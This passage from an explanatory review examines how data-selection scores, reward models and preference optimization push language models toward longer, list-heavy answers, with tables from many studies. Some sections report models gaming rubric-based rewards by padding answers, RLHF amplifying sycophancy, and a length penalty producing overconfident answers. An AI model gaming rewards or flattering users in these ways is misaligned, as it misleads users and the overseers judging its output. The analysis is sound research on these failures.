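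In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from 5.8 million examples. They didn't test selection by length, but their results show how a score can favor one kind of response. When they chose 326,000 examples by IFD, the selection leaned heavily toward ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting Llama 2 model scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, against 43.2 for a model trained on a random selection balanced across sources. On SQuAD, which asks for a short answer from a passage, it scored 17.0, against 87.9 for the model trained on the random selection.

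SQuAD scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer, so extra words lower the score. Ivison and colleagues had seen correct but verbose answers lose points this way in pilot runs, and long conversational answers may explain much of the collapse. Selecting the least predictable examples instead favored FLAN, whose responses are often only a few words long, and the resulting model scored 80.3 on SQuAD but 5.6 on AlpacaEval.

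Only two of the methods tested on this pool beat balanced random selection on average. The better one, RDS+, compares the model's internal representation of each candidate with its representations of a few examples of the target tasks. It averaged 50.9 over seven tests, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection.

### Counting features instead of tokens

*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, which found the 0.92 correlation between text length and active features, also proposes two ways to select examples by their features. The first adds an example if it activates at least one feature that the examples already chosen do not. The second adds an example if the examples already chosen activate less than 80% of its features. The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts that Llama-2-13B followed completely after training on examples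 from Alpaca.

| Examples | Longest responses | Longest instructions | New features | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.4 | 18.3 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| 3,000 | 21.8 | 30.3 | 29.8 | 28.8 |
| 5,000 | 22.0 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 29.0 |

Both feature methods beat longest-response selection at every size, but training on all of Alpaca did better than either, at 36.2%. With 3,000 examples, selecting the longest instructions worked as well as either feature method. Both feature methods go through the dataset from the longest instruction to the shortest, so some of their advantage may come from long instructions. That can't explain the result with 1,000 examples, where selecting the longest instructions did worst.

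The advantage was larger on AlpacaEval 2.0. With 5,000 WizardLM examples, the new-features method had a win rate of 19.6%, against 5.9% for selecting the longest responses. Adjusting for answer length left the gap almost unchanged, at 22.8% against 7.0%. But on the smaller Llama-2-7B, longest-response selection did about as well as the feature methods. With 1,000 Alpaca examples, the model trained on the longest responses followed 20.3% of the IFEval prompts, against 18.9% and 20.0% with the feature methods.

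### How length enters scores without a judge

The simplest of these scores is average log probability, which measures how well the model to be trained already predicts a response y of N tokens:

average log probability = (1/N) log p(y | x)

Perplexity, another common score, is the exponential of the negative average log probability per token, so high probability means low perplexity. Developers who select high-probability responses reason that these fit what the model can already do.

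Dividing by N removes the direct effect of length but not its indirect effects. Tokens late in a response are usually easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher average probabilities, so selecting for high probability favors long responses, while selecting for high perplexity favors short ones.

IFD, short for instruction-following difficulty, compares the model's average loss on the response with and without the instruction. Both averages divide by the same N, which cancels:

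IFD = log p(y | x) / log p(y) = 1 − G / (−log p(y))

Here G is log p(y | x) − log p(y), the total amount by which the instruction makes the response easier to predict. Developers select examples with high IFD, where the instruction helps least with prediction.

The instruction helps most near the start, since the response soon reveals the topic. G therefore grows slowly, while the total loss in the denominator grows with every token. If G is 30 and the loss without the instruction averages 1.5 per token, a 50-token response has an IFD of 1 − 30/75, or 0.60, and a 500-token response has an IFD of 0.96. The longer response looks much harder, although the instruction reduced the total loss by the same amount for both.

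This could explain why IFD picked so many ShareGPT conversations. The formula also favors short instructions, which carry less information and so tend to have a smaller G. Xia and colleagues found that the instructions IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. They attribute this to the high perplexity of short texts, but high perplexity would raise both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so a small G seems the more likely cause.

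LESS, a method from Princeton University, uses gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the model. LESS favors examples whose gradients point the same way as those of the target task:

influence = Σᵢ ηᵢ (gᵢ · hᵢ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖hᵢ‖)

The sum runs over several saved versions of the model, with learning rate ηᵢ, the candidate's gradient gᵢ and the target task's gradient hᵢ. The denominator divides out the size of both gradients, which would otherwise favor short responses. A response's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which point in different directions and partly cancel out. If those directions were unrelated, the average over 400 tokens would be a quarter the size of the average over 25. Normalization corrects this, but LESS still did worse than the random average in three of the four comparisons by Xia and colleagues.

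Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, found a length effect in another kind of score. They put a candidate example into the prompt and measured whether the model then predicted the answers to other tasks better. Perplexity tended to fall as the added text got longer, even if the text was uninformative. They therefore compared each example with random text of the same length:

score = (perplexity after random text − perplexity after the example) / perplexity with neither

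They averaged this over 1,020 tasks and trained a small classifier to find more examples like the high-scoring ones. Llama 3.1 8B trained on 15% of Alpaca selected this way averaged 43.4 on 12 benchmarks, against 40.5 for random selection. Selecting by AlpaGasus grades (40.4) or DEITA scores (40.7) did about as well as random selection. The benchmark comparison leaves out selecting the longest responses, so it doesn't show whether this more elaborate score is better than counting tokens.

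### Long steps in reasoning traces

Average log probability has a less obvious bias when developers use it to choose reasoning traces. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 20 solutions to each of 800 math problems, five from each of four reasoning models. They sampled until they had correct answers, so correctness hardly varied. For each problem, they kept the five solutions with the highest average log probability under Qwen3-4B-Base.

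The selected traces had longer steps, meaning more tokens per sentence. Wang and colleagues trace this to the first token of each step, where the model could take the reasoning in many directions and no single token is very likely. If a trace has S steps and N tokens, its average log probability is

(S/N) × (average for first tokens) + (1 − S/N) × (average for all other tokens)

Longer steps make S/N smaller, so the hard first tokens have less effect on the average. In one of the printed examples, an 8-token step that begins "But again" averages −2.15. A 67-token step with the same opening averages −0.41.

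The selected traces had longer steps but were shorter overall, averaging about 9,800 tokens compared with about 15,400 for the rejected ones. One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote longer steps than the others and got much higher log probabilities, so selecting by probability drew heavily on that model's traces.

Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. One leaves the first token of every step out of the average. The other uses a regression to estimate how much the average changes with S/N, then subtracts that amount. Across four models and two datasets, the two corrections beat an existing score that averages log probability step by step by 6.3 and 9.1 points, respectively. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy after training on 4,000 of the 16,000 traces. AIME is a math contest with 30 problems a year, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

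| Traces selected | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Highest step-by-step log probability | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| Random, equal numbers from each model | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Shortest | 20.8% | 71.2% |
| Longest | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| Highest, first tokens left out | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| Highest after regression | 30.8% | 80.0% |
| Lowest after regression | 28.3% | 77.4% |

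Most of the improvement seems to come from dropping the biased score. On MATH500, random selection beat average log probability by 13.8 points, and the regression beat it by 20.6. Even the traces that the regression ranked lowest trained a better model than random ones. They also beat traces chosen by the step-by-step score, for all four models on all four math tests. The corrected ranking still helps, since its top traces were consistently better than its bottom ones.

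The first token also can't explain the whole gap between the two "But again" steps. Removing it would close only a third of the gap, leaving averages of about −1.51 and −0.33, because the short step's second and third tokens were hard to predict too.

Selecting the longest traces did nearly as well as the corrections, matching one on MATH500 and trailing the other by 2.2 points.

### Harder problems or wordier solutions?

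A trace can be long because the problem is hard or because the model wrote more than it needed to, and ranking a whole dataset by length doesn't separate the two. In *Select2Reason*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ranked 196,000 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 by length and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the longest 10%. The model solved 42.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 33.1% when trained on a random 10% and 46.5% when trained on the full dataset. Training on the shortest traces gave little or no improvement on AIME 2024 and made the model worse on two other contests.

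Much of this effect must come from the problems themselves. One short trace in the paper answers a request to add 6 and 4 and then 30, and another contains no reasoning. The longest traces include more steps that begin with words like "wait" or "alternatively", which are also common in traces for hard problems. Selecting by estimated difficulty instead of length gave 41.0%, and a ranking that combined the two gave 43.3%. Combining them should have helped more if length and difficulty measured very different things.

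Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, argue that the length of reasoning traces matters independently of problem difficulty. They joined pairs of easy problems so that the combined traces were as long as those for single hard problems, and models trained on the two kinds of data performed about equally well. In a second experiment, they held difficulty constant and increased trace length from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%.

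Neither result shows that wordier solutions help. In the first experiment, a pair of problems contains more to learn than one easy problem, so its extra tokens aren't padding. In the second, every dataset had 300 examples, so the model trained on about eight times as many tokens when the traces were longest. The gain could just as easily come from more training as from longer reasoning.

Comparing traces for the same question controls for differences between problems. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from each of four reasoning models. Harder questions needed longer traces, but among traces for the same question, the shorter ones were more often right. On three math contests, the largest DeepSeek-R1 model answered 83.3% of questions correctly with its shortest trace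 and 58.9% with its longest.

Hassid and colleagues then fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on the shortest, longest or random traces for the same questions. Training on the shortest traces improved performance, while training on the longest made the models think for longer without a significant gain. This is the best evidence that extra tokens on the same problem are mostly wasted, and it fits the small test with 50 problems, in which longer correct solutions helped only slightly. Differences in length between problems therefore largely reflect difficulty, while extra length on the same problem more often reflects unproductive reasoning.

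The longest traces were probably also wrong more often, which could explain why they trained worse models. A newer result in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) makes this explanation less likely, because models trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the performance of models trained on correct ones. The paper argues that traces mainly teach patterns of reasoning.

Length also does not explain why some selections succeed. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), choosing traces for a variety of reasoning strategies produced a better model than choosing them at random, although the traces were nearly the same length.

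Long traces pose a further problem for small models, which may reach their length limit before giving an answer. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek-R1 traces.

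## How does biased scoring change the model trained on the data?

A scorer that favors long or heavily formatted responses tends to produce a model that writes them, but the size of the effect depends on the training method. SFT teaches a model to imitate the selected responses, so the model's answers shift roughly as much as selection shifted the data. Preference optimization, which trains a model toward the responses a scorer prefers, can keep increasing length and formatting as training continues. In experiments, it has more than doubled the length of one model's answers and raised another's use of bold type from almost none of its answers to over a quarter.

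### A small bias in a filter

A simplified model shows how a modest length bias affects selection. It is an illustration, not a description of any real dataset. Suppose every response has a quality q and a length ℓ, both measured in standard deviations from the average, normally distributed and independent of each other. The scorer gives some credit for length:

score = q + βℓ

An unbiased scorer has β = 0. With β = 0.5, an extra standard deviation of length raises a response's score as much as an extra half standard deviation of quality.

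A developer keeps the 10% of responses with the highest scores. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the bias splits this advantage between quality and length:

gain in quality = 1.755 / √(1 + β²)

gain in length = 1.755β / √(1 + β²)

| β | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.755 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.78 |
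| 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

At β = 0.5, the filter still achieves 89% of the quality gain of an unbiased one, but the selected responses are 0.78 standard deviations longer than average. If the original responses averaged 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, the selected ones would average about 278.

When β is small, the shift in length grows in proportion to β and the loss of quality in proportion to β², so a developer who checks whether the selected examples are good could easily miss the bias. Stricter filters make the shift larger. DEITA's smaller selection kept 2% of its pool, and at that rate a β of 0.5 would raise the average length of the selected examples by 1.08 standard deviations.

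Quality and length are related in real data. If their correlation were 0.3, selecting responses with even an unbiased scorer would raise average length by 0.53 standard deviations, because better responses would tend to be longer.

### Why preference optimization can go further

SFT loss is lowest when the model produces responses in the same proportions as the training data, so a model trained on responses averaging 278 tokens should write about 278 tokens on average for similar instructions. The scorer has no further influence once the developer has chosen the data.

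In the usual form of preference optimization, the model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started. If training worked perfectly, the result would be

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(k × r(x, y))

where k is the strength of optimization, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. In the illustration above, with the score as the reward, this raises average quality by k and average length by kβ. Length and quality rise in the same ratio as they did with the filter, but a filter can't select anything longer than the longest response it has, whereas a developer can raise k or repeat the process.

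Length also has an advantage that the illustration leaves out, because a feature moves further when the model's own responses vary more in it. A model's answers to a question may vary more in length than in quality, since the model can't easily exceed its own ability. If the standard deviation of quality were half as large, the quality gain would fall to a quarter of k, and at β = 0.5 length would rise twice as much as quality. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a model can usually change its formatting more easily than the quality of its answers.

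Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For any bounded feature g of a response,

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(k × r)) / average of exp(k × r)

with both the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's responses. Their subject is flattery, but g could equally be the length of a response, if there is a maximum, or whether it contains a list. A feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in responses with high rewards. They proved a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks one.

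The theorem also implies that optimization can't amplify the use of lists if the starting model never writes them. The direction of the change can also reverse as k grows, because a few responses with extremely high rewards come to dominate the average.

Repeated optimization compounds the effect of a biased score. Suppose a model uses lists in 30% of its answers, and the reward model adds a fixed bonus to any answer with a list but otherwise scores the two kinds alike. If k times the bonus is 1, one round of optimization multiplies the odds of a list by e, or about 2.7, and the share of answers with lists rises to 54%. If the developer repeats the process from the new model with the same bonus, the share rises to 76% after the second round and 90% after the third.

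SFT can also become part of such a loop if a developer has the newly trained model write more responses, filters them with the same scorer and fine-tunes again.

### What SFT copies

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied how much a model learns from another model's answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and on ChatGPT answers from an existing research dataset. In an initial evaluation, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

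The answers quickly became more like ChatGPT's in style. The last column of the table compares two sets of ChatGPT's answers with each other, which gives a rough upper limit for imitation.

| Measure | Original LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
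| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The models answered factual questions less accurately after training on the conversations. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17% to 10%, and the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, one of the imitation models produced an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

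Part of the drop on Natural Questions may be an effect of style, as with SQuAD, because the test credits only exact matches. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge a tension between conversational data and such benchmarks. But the models didn't improve on multiple-choice questions or coding either. When the researchers instead trained on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, the scores rose to 22% and 27%, so SFT can improve accuracy on a narrow task when the data matches it.

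This experiment shows that SFT transmits style efficiently, so a style shift in selected data is likely to reach the model. Because the experiment involved no quality filter, it doesn't show how large a shift a biased scorer would cause.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that. They took 50 questions whose answers GPT-4o had graded highly and had GPT-4o rewrite those answers to add various biasing features. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either the clean answers or high-scoring altered ones. They call the biases in the altered training data implicit, by which they mean richer detail, extra length, written-out reasoning and emotional tone.

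The altered answers could plausibly pass a quality filter. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time from 1 to 10, making them wordier lowered the average score only from 9.12 to 8.78. The fine-tuned models then answered 92 new questions. GPT-4o and JudgeLM, a smaller judge fine-tuned for grading, scored these answers on the same scale.

| Training data | Score from GPT-4o | Score from JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
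| No further training | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean answers | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 10 biased answers | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 clean answers | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 biased answers | 8.79 | 7.99 |
| 1,050 Alpaca examples | 8.73 | 7.78 |

GPT-4o preferred the models trained on clean answers, and JudgeLM preferred those trained on biased ones. A developer who checked the result with JudgeLM would have concluded that the biased data was better. But on two sets of difficult exam questions, both judges gave higher grades to the model trained on clean answers.

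In Gao and colleagues' mixed datasets, once the 50 answers made up less than 5% of the training data, GPT-4o rated the resulting models about the same whether those answers were clean, biased or additional Alpaca examples. This casts doubt on their conclusion that a small set of high-scoring examples influences a model more than a much larger ordinary set.

The study has other weaknesses as a test of biased selection. GPT-4o helped choose the clean answers, wrote the altered ones and graded the results, so the clean-trained models may have scored higher partly because their training data matched GPT-4o's preferences. All the results are judge scores, and the study did not separately measure how long or elaborate the models' answers became. It is also hard to tell exactly what the biased answers looked like, because Gao and colleagues describe keeping an altered answer only if GPT-4o gave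 it at least 9, yet GPT-4o's average score for answers with inserted factual errors was 4.00.

### Reinforcement learning that mostly added length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues give the best evidence that preference optimization turns a length preference into longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), at the time the standard reinforcement learning method for this purpose, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes on Stack Exchange determined which technical answer was better. In RLCD, a language model was prompted to write both good and bad replies.

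To see how much of the improvement was due to length, they sorted responses from before and after PPO into ranges 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each range. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences:

non-length reward gain = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (average reward after PPO − average reward before PPO)

Here b is a length range, n_b is the number of responses in it, and N is the total number of responses. This figure would equal the total gain in reward if PPO had made the model write better answers of the same length, and would be zero if PPO had only moved the model from short answers to long ones.

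| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

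When Singhal and colleagues compared WebGPT answers of similar length from before and after PPO, only 2% of the reward gain remained. That figure is rough because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. In a second run, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the answers closer in length, and the share was 15.1%. On Stack, the answers were already near the length limit before PPO, so the model had less room to gain reward by writing more.

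This method also counts any reward for the useful information a longer answer adds as an effect of length, so a low share doesn't mean that the rest of the gain was all bias.

The first rows of the table show that the reward models amplified a mild preference for longer answers in the data. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would match the human choice only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between reward and length across eight answers to the same question was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training to find out why. On most pairs, the two answers' rewards stayed close together, which suggests that the models learned little from them. The models' confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn in data that was otherwise hard to predict.

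Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on 500 prompts, with average token counts in parentheses. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged the comparisons.

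| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 comparisons, a two-point gap could easily be chance. Training on thousands of preferences therefore gave the learned reward models no measurable advantage over counting tokens.

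The success of a model trained with a length reward doesn't prove that annotators also judged answers by length. On WebGPT, that model wrote only 18 tokens more than the SFT model but won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave even longer text and a win rate of 48%. Removing the drift penalty also produced longer answers but lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, PPO with a length reward can improve answers in ways that the reward doesn't measure.

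DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. But neither method always lengthens answers. PPO didn't make answers longer when Singhal and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer harmless replies. That model's reward had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are often both short and harmless.

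Those models are obsolete, but the same growth in answer length appears in recent work with a different kind of reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on models trained against rubrics, in which a grader checks each answer against a list of items. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training, and on the medical benchmark HealthBench from 2,067 to 3,444. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with items that require something to be absent. The paper reports this as a correlation, not proof of cause, though it is what one would expect if most items reward adding material and few penalize excess.

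### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to keep PPO from lengthening answers. Four of them changed PPO itself:

- a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model
- rescaling rewards by their recent average and spread
- subtracting reward for length
- leaving long outputs out of training

The other three changed the reward model's training data. One balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, another added pairs in which an answer to the question beats an answer to a different question, and the third kept only the pairs that were difficult for an earlier reward model. The table gives win rates against standard PPO, again with average tokens in parentheses, so a figure below 50% means the change made the answers worse.

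| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (SFT model) | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Stronger drift penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Reward rescaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | Training failed | Training failed | 44% (72) |
| Long outputs left out | 48% (127) | Training failed | Training failed |
| Balanced preference data | No result | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
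| Added mismatched pairs | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| Difficult pairs only | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

"Training failed" means that the reward didn't rise. When a length penalty stops PPO from raising the reward, the reward model's scores probably depended on little besides length.

No change worked on every dataset. Reward rescaling on WebGPT cut answers from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in win rate. Balancing the data worked best on Stack, where the model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat standard PPO. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, reward still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing, so equal numbers of long and short winners don't guarantee a reward model that ignores length.

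The annotators may themselves have favored longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues note. If they did, the table overstates the cost of shortening them.

A length penalty can shorten a model's answers as intended but also make some of them less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Compared with runs without the penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

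Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as one bias replacing another. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to favor confidence, so pressure to be brief could lead a model to drop them. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level across four runs, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The mechanism is less certain, because confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a lot. Shorter answers might have hurt accuracy directly, for example by leaving out reasoning that helped the model reach the answer.

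### How a few hundred pairs changed the formatting

Zhang and colleagues traced a formatting bias from the preference data through the reward model to the finished assistant. They started with about 72,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which a response contained bold type or a list. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had one of these formats and the rejected response was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward model chose the formatted version in 200 test pairs.

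| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Each column shows results for models whose training data included only that kind of biased pair. Adding pairs that favored lists, at 0.7% of the training data (at most about 500 pairs), raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. A share of 0.14% was enough to produce most of that increase.

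The design helps explain why so few pairs had such a large effect. The researchers had removed all the other lists, so every list in the reward model's training data was in a preferred response. The same number of biased pairs would probably matter less in a dataset with thousands of lists in both good and bad responses. But the experiment is realistic for features that are rare in the original data, such as bold type in UltraFeedback. Developers who combine several datasets could also introduce such a bias without noticing.

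Zhang and colleagues then trained a Llama-3-8B SFT model that had little formatting bias, using a reward model trained with both kinds of biased pairs. They compared three methods. In offline DPO, the SFT model generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and worst, and the SFT model is trained on these pairs. Iterative DPO repeats this for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with the newly trained model generating the responses for the next round. In PPO, the model generates new responses and learns from them throughout training.

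| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

The two methods that kept collecting new responses increased bold type far more than offline DPO did, although all three used the same number of prompts. After its first round, iterative DPO had about as much formatting bias as offline DPO did after training on three times as many pairs. Most of the difference therefore came from the later rounds, in which the model wrote new responses, not from the amount of data.

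This may happen because each round gives the reward model more opportunities to act on the same preference for bold type. If the SFT model uses bold in 0.37% of its answers and writes five answers per prompt, only about one prompt in 54 will have a bold answer for the reward model to pick. Once the rate has reached 4.2%, about one prompt in five will.

The win rate also rose, even after correcting for length, while school math scores changed by only a few points. Some of the rise in win rate may be due to real improvement and some to formatting, since GPT-4 Turbo favored bold type and lists in the same paper's audit of scorers.

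The deliberately biased pairs probably weren't necessary for a large shift in formatting, since ordinary preference data can apparently have as much effect. Zhang and colleagues also tested two published models that other groups had trained from the same SFT model, using reward models trained on more preference data with no deliberately added bias. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold in 41.5% of its answers. The one trained with PPO used bold in only 7.85% but lists in 57.4%.

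### Why deleting formatted examples was not enough

Removing every formatted example from the preference data brought the reward model close to neutral. In a separate test, the model trained on the remaining pairs chose the bold version 49% of the time and the list version 52.5%, compared with about 90% for both in the model trained on all the data.

But lists are so common that the deletion removed 57% of the pairs, and the reward model became less accurate. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety questions. These figures exclude test pairs in which only one response was formatted, so the loss of a formatting shortcut doesn't explain the drops.

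Deleting the biased pairs also did not stop the trained model from using more formatting. Zhang and colleagues used the reward model with no added biased pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already formatted its answers heavily. After offline DPO, it used bold and lists even more often. With best-of-N sampling, formatted answers also became more common as the number of candidates grew.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a remaining bias toward bold type. The 57.5% preference in their first test is weak evidence of such a bias, since it barely exceeds what chance could produce in 200 pairs and the second test found no preference. Alternatively, the reward model may have favored something that often accompanies formatting. Lists may be more common in longer or more complete answers, so a reward model trained without any lists could still give high scores to answers that contain them.

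## Does biased scoring explain why deployed assistants are wordy and list-heavy?

Biased scoring probably makes some deployed assistants wordier, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. In laboratory experiments, training models toward a biased score made their answers longer and added formatting. But commercial assistants vary greatly in how much they write, and some newer versions write far less than those they replaced.

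### Extra words on simple requests

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a few words in reply. Some prompts are unclear inputs such as "42", where a short request for clarification is enough. The others ask for a single fact or a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear, then counted the characters a model wrote beyond that:

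excess = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The table shows the median excess for some of the models. The last column averages the three medians.

| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
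| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66 |

When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a one-word answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 added a bulleted list of facts about Jupiter and a closing sentence that repeated the answer. But several leading models typically added only about 50 characters to a factual answer, roughly one short sentence.

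Borisov and colleagues report that excess length tended to rise with release date, but the correlation across 57 models was only 0.21, which could easily be chance. Changes within model families are more informative. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the excess on coding requests fell by about 95%, while the excess on unclear inputs more than tripled. The average excess for the GLM models fell by about 95% between versions 4.5 and 4.7. Part of that drop could be an artifact, because the researchers could exclude a model's reasoning only if the provider returned it separately from the answer. Still, several strong models had little excess length, so a capable assistant doesn't have to be wordy.

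A comparison on ordinary chat prompts includes newer models. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a study they later updated with models from 2026, compared answers from three assistants with GPT-4o's answers to the same 333 prompts. GPT-4o-mini identified which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Their measure works out to a simple difference:

strength = (pairs where the model shows more of the trait − pairs where GPT-4o does) / all pairs

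| Trait | GPT-5.3 Chat | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| More structured formatting | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Numbered list | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| More bold and italics | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

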